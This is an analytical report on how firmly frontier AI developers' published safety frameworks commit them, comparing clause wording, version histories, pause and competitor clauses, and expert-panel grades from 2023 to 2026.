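# How firmly AI developers' safety frameworks commit them: comparisons across companies and versions, 2023 to 2026

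## What safety frameworks are and how their clauses can bind

A safety framework is a standing policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks and limit the risks it finds. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Frameworks most often address models that could help someone build a biological weapon, could automate cyberattacks, or could do AI research at the level of a human expert. A framework covers a company's models in general, unlike a system card, which reports on one model at its release.

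METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its catalogue *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In its running account of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes the goal as offering "an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from". OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

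Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols of this kind. Four more have joined since. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, published theirs that summer. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA all published first versions within two weeks in February 2025, bringing the total to twelve developers. Zhu (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026 in *Silent Revision*, a study of how the frameworks change between versions. The March 2025 edition of METR's catalogue also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but doesn't include them in the twelve.

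### Thresholds and if-then commitments

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a model capability that would pose a severe risk unless the developer added protection. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer is committed to a response it specified in advance. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called such promises "if-then commitments."

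OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that open an unprecedented new route. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. Astra was the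 first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which triggered the requirement for safeguards during development.

OpenAI controls most of the steps in that chain. It wrote the threshold, decides whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed it, and judges when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. (OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, that it had strengthened the requirements behind that phrase.) An if-then commitment can therefore use the firmest possible verb and still leave much to the developer's judgment.

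How much a clause leaves open depends partly on whether an outsider could check its trigger. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tied a fresh assessment of a model to a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute", its measure of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed that threshold.

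### Firm, conditional and discretionary provisions

Some analysts count the commitments in a framework. A commitment is a statement by which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A typical framework contains dozens. Zhu traced 73 from Anthropic's first policy and 41 from OpenAI's beta framework.

A firm provision is a commitment that uses "must", "will" or an equivalent and leaves the developer no discretion. For example, Microsoft promises in its February 2026 framework that, at least every twelve months, "we will have an explicit discussion" of how the framework may need to improve. A firm provision is not necessarily demanding, since Microsoft can keep this promise by holding a meeting.

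A discretionary provision uses words such as "may", "consider" or "as appropriate" to leave the developer free to act or not. The first page of xAI's Risk Management Framework, for example, introduces the thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. xAI could use none of them without contradicting that sentence.

A conditional provision applies only if a stated event occurs. For example, Meta wrote in its first framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

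A clause that begins with "if" can be firm or weak once its condition is met. Meta's clause is conditional but firm, because it leaves the company no option once both events have occurred. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy attached both a duty and a permission to one condition, that a model required the ASL-3 safeguards (the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels") and the company could not put them in place at once. In that case Anthropic "will act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "may approve the use of interim measures", so long as these give the same level of assurance. Once the condition is met, the "will" clause is as firm as an unconditional "will", while the "may" clause never becomes an obligation. A tally that counted both as "conditional" would miss the most important difference between them.

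Many clauses fit the scheme badly. Amazon writes that when a model crosses one of its thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". The verb is firm, but Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary", which constrains nothing because the condition is the company's own opinion.

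Verbs such as "intend", "aim" and "expect" raise a different difficulty, since they promise less than "will" and more than "may". Zhu arranges the whole range as a ladder:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Putting present-tense statements at the top of the scale is a judgement call. It treats OpenAI's statement that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" without sufficient safeguards as equivalent to "we will not", which seems the natural way to read a policy document. A stricter reader could take such a sentence as a description of current practice that the company may drop, and the choice affects any total based on the scale.

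The verb also determines only part of what a clause obliges a company to do. Zhu distinguishes six aspects of a commitment that can change how it binds: its scope, its threshold or trigger, the person or body responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, and the consequence. Changes of scope, responsible actor and consequence make up most of the significant changes in Zhu's data, so a clause can keep the word "will" and still commit the company to less. Zhu treats a list that follows "for example" as illustration only, but a list that follows "including" as fixing the scope of a commitment, so dropping an item changes the commitment.

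A pause clause sets out when the developer will delay or stop training or deployment, and a competitor clause lets safeguards or thresholds depend on what other developers do.

### The versions to date

Any judgment about a framework's wording applies to one dated version, and some frameworks change often. The table lists the versions that six developers had published as of September 2026. The dates come from Zhu's corpus, and Anthropic's own list matches them through version 3.3.

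| Developer and framework | First public version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023) | 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023) | 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
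| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025) | 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Draft (10 Feb 2025) | Second draft (20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025) | February 2026 |

OpenAI may soon replace version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still assessing Astra under the framework, in a post that linked to the 2025 update.

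Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a framework changed. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a single footnote, while Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. Two files with the same version label can also differ. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same address or under the same label, and judged most of the differences immaterial. The exception was Meta, whose replacement file of March 2025 changed the substance of two commitments, including the scope of the whole framework.

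Developers also make commitments in companion documents, which they publish beside the framework and revise separately. Anthropic, for example, keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company removed one goal as complete in October 2026. That goal was worded firmly, as "We will establish" an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, but the company added that it had "moderate confidence" of success. A commitment moved from a framework into a companion document still exists, but people who read only the framework will not find it.

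### Why the wording now has legal weight

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change within thirty days, with a justification. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU AI Office within five business days.

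A company that must comply with its own framework has a reason to care whether it wrote "will" or "may", and some developers have responded by writing a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has had a comparable Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. Anyone who wants to know what a regulator could hold either company to will probably need to read both of that company's documents.

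### What a catalogue records

METR's catalogue is the broadest survey of what the frameworks contain. Its first edition, in August 2024, identified nine elements common to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the 2025 editions checked all twelve frameworks for them. In the December 2025 edition, all twelve had measures to limit misuse of deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified when or how often evaluations take place. Eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full capabilities.

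METR quotes passages at length, but it counts only whether an element is present, not how strongly the developer promises it. It includes xAI among the nine developers with thresholds, quoting the sentence about what xAI "may utilize". Meta gets the same entry in the same row for "we will stop development".

Even whether a framework contains an element depends on who reads it. Four of METR's nine counts rose between the March and December 2025 editions, and none fell. Some of that rise may be progress, since xAI published a new version in between. But NVIDIA gained two elements (conditions for halting development, and accountability) and Cohere gained one (deployment mitigations), although Zhu's corpus contains only one version of each of these two companies' frameworks, from February 2025. On that evidence, METR read the same two documents differently the second time.

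Analysts have used four methods to assess how strongly a developer has bound itself. Some read one text as a lawyer reads a contract, to work out what its clauses oblige the company to do. Others give the framework a criterion score on each of a list of requirements and combine the scores into a total. Expert panels have graded developers' frameworks. Some researchers compare the commitments in a version pair, meaning two consecutive versions of one developer's framework, and record every material change, meaning one that alters what a commitment requires and not merely its wording. From these records they can calculate a weakening share, which is the fraction of the earlier version's materially changed commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved out of the framework.

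## Close readings of what single texts oblige

A reader who wants to know how firmly a framework binds its developer will probably first ask what share of the text is firm, what share conditional and what share discretionary. The large surveys do not report these shares. METR counted how many developers include each element. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, against a set of criteria. They noted that most of the twelve use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development, but this counts developers and does not show how many clauses are discretionary. Zhu's ladder of verbs could be used to count clauses, though anyone doing so would first have to settle some awkward cases.

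Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the same promise at two strengths. In a table of capability thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans for a model that can automate AI research. The list begins with "We will" and includes "moonshot R&D for security" projects, so an analyst who classified commitments by their verbs would record those projects as firm. But according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments from elsewhere, and the moonshot projects come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The analyst has to choose which of the two strengths to record.

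Anthropic promises to publish assessments called Risk Reports every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic "will" either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This wording firmly commits Anthropic to disclosing noteworthy changes, but leaves it free to make them.

A percentage of firm clauses would also give every clause the same weight. Anthropic's promise to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would count as much as a firm promise to delay a model. A developer could raise its percentage by adding firm promises about meetings. For these reasons, an outsider can probably learn more from a close reading of a few important clauses than from a percentage.

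### An affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, closely read version 2 of OpenAI's framework to see what it obliges the company to do. The study appeared in September 2025, five months after that version. Its method comes from affordance theory, which began in ecological psychology and concerns what an object makes possible for a particular person. A staircase, for example, affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Jenny Davis, a co-author, had earlier helped develop a model that grades how strongly an object steers people toward or away from an action. Researchers had already applied that model to policies and school curricula as well as physical things.

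The model has six terms:

- "Allow" is neutral and leaves an action open.
- "Encourage" and "discourage" make an action more or less likely.
- "Request" pushes people toward an action that they can still decline.
- "Demand" and "refuse" compel or block an action, and nobody can work around them.

Coggins and colleagues rank "allow" as the weakest, followed by "encourage", "request" and "demand". This scale does not exactly match the distinction between firm and discretionary provisions, because firmness depends on a provision's wording, while whether it counts as a "demand" depends on whether people can get around it.

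The model's second half, "conditions", covers whether someone notices the opportunity, has the skill to use it, and has the cultural and institutional standing to do so. The study looks at OpenAI Leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards), and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee.

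#### Which risks OpenAI evaluates

To measure coverage, Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the academic literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework "demands" evaluation in none of these categories. It "requests" some evaluation in three and some research in another three, and only "allows" evaluation in the remaining 18.

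OpenAI's three Tracked Categories map unevenly onto the three repository categories they cover. Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities all fall under one, on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. AI self-improvement falls under the other two, "governance failure" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". OpenAI's figure would have been higher if the repository had divided weapons more finely.

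The 24 categories also include toxic content, environmental harm and AI welfare. OpenAI wrote its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so one would not expect it to cover most of that list. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for other problems outside the framework. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it evaluated them for problems including bias, hallucinations and deception.

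Two narrower criticisms seem stronger to me than the count, and neither depends on how the repository draws its categories.

OpenAI's framework does not cover lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, and it provides for research on nuclear and radiological weapons but not for systematic evaluation. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can cause severe harm without being measurable or new.

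#### Who decides

The rest of the study goes through passages on the three actors and assigns each a code.

| Passage in OpenAI's framework | Actor | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair | Leadership | Requests sole control over who carries out evaluations |
| Leadership is responsible for resourcing | Leadership | Requests sole control over resources |
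| Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" | Leadership | Allows it to bypass evaluations |
| The same passage | Advisory group | Refuses any blocking of Leadership's decisions |
| Leadership can approve or reject recommendations, with board committee oversight | Leadership | Allows rejection; requests accountability |
| OpenAI removes the "low" and "medium" capability levels | Leadership | Encourages deployment at "Medium" without extra safeguards |
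| The group reviews capability reports and decides on next steps | Advisory group | Requests recommendations at High or Critical; discourages them at "Medium" |
| OpenAI favours evaluations that keep up with faster releases | Advisory group | Requests capacity for quick evaluations |
| The group "will strive" for targeted, non-disruptive recommendations | Advisory group | Requests undisruptive recommendations |
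| The committee will have visibility and can review decisions | Board committee | Requests oversight |
| The board "may reverse a decision" | Board committee | Requests intervention when required |

Coggins and colleagues conclude from these codes that the framework lets the chief executive deploy dangerous systems, "especially if other AI developers do so", and that it does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

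#### Testing the argument

The conclusion is based on the passages that give Leadership the final say and on the claim that a framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and so cannot compel anyone.

The claim that a PDF cannot "demand" anything would apply equally to contracts and statutes, which are also documents. Laws bind people because courts, regulators and officials act on them. If no document could demand anything, no company's framework could reach the top of the scale, however strictly the company worded it. We would know that the result was "demands none" before reading the text, and that result could not distinguish OpenAI's framework from Anthropic's, or version 2 from the beta.

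The study also departs from its own premise. It codes the sentence that denies the advisory group a "filibuster" as "refuses", which ranks with "demands" at the top of the scale. If a sentence in a PDF can take a power from the group in a way nobody can work around, another sentence in the same PDF could presumably impose a duty in the same way.

A defender could reply that the chief executive outranks the group, so the company's hierarchy enforces the refusal, whereas nobody inside the company enforces a duty on the chief executive. This is reasonable, but it concerns institutions, which belong to the "conditions" half of the model. The tables code only mechanisms, and Coggins and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse the regulatory environment.

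Their evidence about OpenAI's institutions is mixed. They point out that the board failed to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023, when it dismissed him and he returned within days. They also write that Altman co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest check in the text, and "requests" understates it, because a board that reverses a decision overrules the chief executive.

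The law has also changed since the study appeared. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is also uncertain how far a regulator could rely on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company has a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

The finding about "Medium" capabilities is the weakest of the three. Version 2 has no "Medium" level, so the label comes from the beta framework, as does the study's example, OpenAI's release of its o1 model in 2024. Removing the level left models below High without prescribed safeguards, which fits "allows" better than "encourages" on the study's scale.

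The most serious omission is the framework's central provision, OpenAI's statement that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" without sufficient safeguards. None of the eleven coded entries covers it. The provision is conditional, and it is firm once a model reaches High. Together, the provision and the governance passages support a narrower conclusion than the study's title: OpenAI has firmly bound itself to have sufficient safeguards, and its chief executive decides whether they are sufficient, though the board can reverse that decision.

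None of these objections undermines the findings on Leadership, because those findings rest on the framework's wording. The chief executive appoints the advisers, funds their work, may reject their advice and may decide without them. Another developer could have written those clauses differently, so close reading can show how frameworks differ on this point.

### The pause and competitor clauses

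Besides their point about "may consider", Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They also noted that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. They were describing the 2025 frameworks, and the picture in the current texts is more complicated, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI.

#### Anthropic

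Anthropic puts its pause clauses in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of the clauses require delay, and both concern only "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
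- AI progress has doubled its pace, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of the doubling. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of growth happen in one, so effective scale grows about 81-fold. Since July, Anthropic has also specified that steady or slowing overall progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

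The first delay clause applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The other applies when competitors are careful. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or is about to have a highly capable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it has done so.

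These two clauses leave a gap. If even one rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, Anthropic is no longer in the lead and its competitors are no longer all careful, so neither clause requires a delay. Anthropic's reason, given in its introduction, is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a Risk Report and on the deployment or development plans that follow from it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. That requirement is firm, but it does not dictate what they decide.

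For all other cases, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix in version 3.1: "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to improve safety. Anthropic's changelog paraphrases this more weakly as "may consider pausing". On its page about the policy's versions, Anthropic presents the addition as a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A company has that freedom anyway, so the sentence signals an intention but creates no duty.

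Anthropic may still use the freedom. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in late 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay proactive and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it. A pause on those terms looks discretionary, and no clause in the appendix would have required it.

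#### OpenAI

OpenAI's competitor clause, which Coggins and colleagues reproduce in an endnote, works as an exception to the safeguard requirements at High and Critical. If another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
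- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- shares information to support that claim.

The study's summary, that the framework allows more dangerous deployments "especially if other AI developers do so", omits these limits, though the endnote includes them. The limit on added overall risk may be weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little. That condition is therefore probably easiest to meet in the situation that triggers the clause. Requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's also sets no fixed minimum, because the minimum depends on the other developer's safeguards.

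#### The clauses compared

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's framework.

| Developer and clause | Wording | Condition | Who decides | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Highly capable model; clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; no strong argument yet that risk is contained | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Conditional, then firm; lapses when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead |
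| Anthropic: careful competitors | "we will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show that risk is contained; Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs | Same | Conditional, then firm |
| Anthropic: a competitor has a better safeguard | "We will make a significant effort to meet or exceed" it | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Same | Firm as to effort; no duty to delay |
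| Anthropic: all other cases | "we would strongly consider pausing" | None | Same | Discretionary |
| OpenAI: deployment | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" without sufficient safeguards | Model reaches High | Chief executive or designee, usually after advice; the board may reverse | Conditional, then firm |
| OpenAI: development | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | Model reaches Critical | Same | Conditional, then firm |
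| OpenAI: competitor clause | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Confirmed High or Critical system at another developer; four limits met | Same | Discretionary, within firm limits |

Anthropic's appendix uses "we" throughout and names no decision-maker, so the entries in its fourth column come from the policy's general rules on who approves plans and interprets the text.

The table leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three replaced their frameworks between April and June 2026, so quotations from older versions, such as Meta's "we will stop development", do not show what binds them now. METR's latest counts of halting conditions also rely partly on texts that are no longer in force.

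The two companies in the table use firmer verbs than Stelling and colleagues' remark suggests. Only Anthropic's residual sentence resembles "may consider". Most of the discretion lies in the conditions, which each company judges for itself.

The two companies also treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it may loosen a requirement, so the requirement stands if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. Counting verbs would not reveal this difference, because both companies use firm language for their main requirements.

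## Grades from expert panels and individual raters

Close reading shows what a few clauses oblige a company to do, but it is too slow for comparing many companies. A quicker method is to ask experts to grade the documents, as the Future of Life Institute did in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It has published three more editions: *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July 2025, a second *AI Safety Index* (2025) that December, and *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026.

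### How the panel arrives at a grade

For each edition, the institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire and sort it into grading sheets for six domains. One domain, "Safety Frameworks", covers the published frameworks. Six to eight outside experts then grade the companies. Most of the experts are academics, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the rest come from nonprofits.

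Each reviewer gives each company a letter grade from A+ to F in some or all of the domains. The institute converts the letters to numbers (from 4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A and 3.7 for A- down to 0 for F), averages them, and converts the average back to a letter. It appears to round down, since it reports an average of 2.65 as C+ even though B-, at 2.7, is closer.

No formula sets how much each indicator counts, so reviewers can weight the same indicators differently. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute in summer 2025 that they had put most weight on risk treatment and governance, because if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that the panel split between B and D.

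Headlines usually quote the overall grade, which is the average of six domain scores. Only one of these, the framework grade, bears on how firmly a company has committed itself in writing. The other domains include safety benchmark results, whistleblowing policies, lobbying, and whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In summer 2026, xAI received an F overall but a D for its framework, while Anthropic received a C+ overall and a B- for its framework.

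### The framework grades

The table gives the framework grade of five developers in each edition, with the panel's average score where the institute published it.

| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.67) | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | D- (0.90) | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
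| Meta | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |

The latest changes are hard to measure because the 2026 scores are missing. If the institute still rounds down, Anthropic's rise to B- could be a gain of 0.05 points or of more than 0.3. OpenAI's score could have fallen by up to a quarter of a point even though its grade stayed at C+.

Meta's and xAI's first grades reflect the lack of a framework, since neither company had published one by December 2024. A company without a framework does not always get an F, though. In summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers without one, each got a D-, one step below xAI. The Future of Life Institute says they gained a little credit for signing broader safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

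Grades also reflect how well a framework is expected to protect society, rather than how binding its clauses are. On the scale that the Future of Life Institute gave its first panel, a C meant that the framework "will probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk" and that some outside oversight encouraged the company to follow it. A B required a high degree of confidence in that protection and robust outside oversight. A framework full of firm promises about a narrow set of risks could therefore score badly. The institute has since reworded the scale for at least one other domain, so these definitions may not fit the 2026 grades exactly.

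### What changed between editions

The panel and its materials changed each time, so the table does not necessarily show steady improvement from left to right.

| Edition | Evidence up to | Panel | Framework grading sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Seven reviewers | Eight indicators, including "conditional pauses" |
| Summer 2025 | 24 June 2025 | Six: Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell in | Four indicators, taken from SaferAI |
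| December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | Eight: Sharon Li and Yi Zeng in | Same four, alongside the EU Code of Practice |
| Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | Seven: Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman out, Robert Trager in | Same four, with some US state laws added for reference |

Only four people served on every panel: Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur.

Between the first two editions, the institute replaced its eight indicators with four and no longer gave "conditional pauses" a separate heading. Over the same period, Meta and xAI published their first frameworks, OpenAI replaced its beta, and Google DeepMind issued a second version. All five scores rose, but readers cannot tell from the grades alone how much of the rise came from better documents. At least some of it must have for Meta and xAI, which went from having no framework to having one.

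Between the two 2025 editions, Anthropic's score rose from 2.15 to 2.65 and OpenAI's from 2.00 to 2.55, although the four indicators stayed the same and neither company published a new version of its framework between the evidence deadlines.

The two new reviewers probably don't explain the change on their own. If all eight reviewers had graded OpenAI, and the original six had kept their average of 2.00, the newcomers would have had to average 4.2, almost an A+, to produce the new average. More likely, some reviewers skipped the domain in one edition, or returning reviewers changed their minds. The evidence also differed between editions, because Anthropic answered the questionnaire for the first time in December, while OpenAI answered it both times.

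Whatever the cause, the panel's average can shift by about half a point while the text stays the same. That is more than a full grade step, so most of the changes in the table are too small to show that a framework improved or got worse. Google DeepMind's rise of 0.95 in December 2025 is larger and followed version 3.0 of its framework, so it probably reflects the new text to some extent. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers praised the framework for "introducing early-warning evaluations", tests meant to flag a dangerous capability before a model reaches it. But the framework's first version already included a plan for such tests, which was quoted in the December 2024 grading sheet.

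The choice of documents is a further problem in the latest edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel graded the xAI framework of 20 August 2025, although xAI had replaced it on 30 December. xAI's grade therefore fell from D+ to D on a text that had also been in force for the previous edition. For Anthropic, the sheet combined the Responsible Scaling Policy with the Frontier Compliance Framework, including the latter's numerical definition of large-scale harm (more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage). For OpenAI, it listed only the Preparedness Framework, although the company had published its own compliance document in May. Reviewers have complained in several editions that thresholds lack numbers, so the inclusion of its compliance framework may have helped Anthropic.

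### How much the index owes to SaferAI

The four indicators are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI's criteria, which Stelling and colleagues used, have the same four parts, and the overlap extends beyond these headings.

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute stated that the safety framework domain of its index "imports" SaferAI's assessment, and attributed any differences between the two sets of scores to its panel's weightings. In December 2025, the institute credited SaferAI with the whole analysis in the domain in one passage, but wrote in another that the index draws on SaferAI's indicators and leaves all scoring to the panel. By summer 2026, the institute's staff were building their own sheets from underlying evidence that SaferAI supplied.

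The two assessments are not independent, because SaferAI chose what to look for and provided much of the evidence that the panel graded. If both rate a company highly, the panel's rating adds less support than it would if the panel had started from the frameworks alone. An error or omission in SaferAI's evidence could also affect both ratings. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows where SaferAI and the panel weighed similar facts differently.

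The Future of Life Institute's December 2024 grades drew less on SaferAI's work. The institute named SaferAI's ratings as a related project, but based the structure of the framework section on work by METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

### The finding on pause commitments

In its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making the pause depend on competitors. This is the most direct statement in any edition about how binding the commitments are.

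The executive summary attributes the criticism to "reviewers", but the chapter on frameworks attributes to a single reviewer the judgment that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The points about the other three developers also come from one reviewer, possibly the same person. The finding may therefore rest on one or two of the seven panel members, although the institute presented it as a main result. In its recommendations, the institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course on pauses.

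The evidence also varies by company. For OpenAI, the reviewer cited the competitor clause, which permits weaker safeguards, but that is not quite the same as cancelling a pause. OpenAI had already published the clause in April 2025, before the panel graded the framework in both 2025 editions, and neither edition's summary of the domain mentions it.

The reviewer said Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In 2024, the institute had summarized the first version as stating that development "may be paused" if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. If that summary is accurate, the original commitment was already discretionary. Both the 2024 and summer 2025 panels had complained that no framework defined its conditions for pausing well enough.

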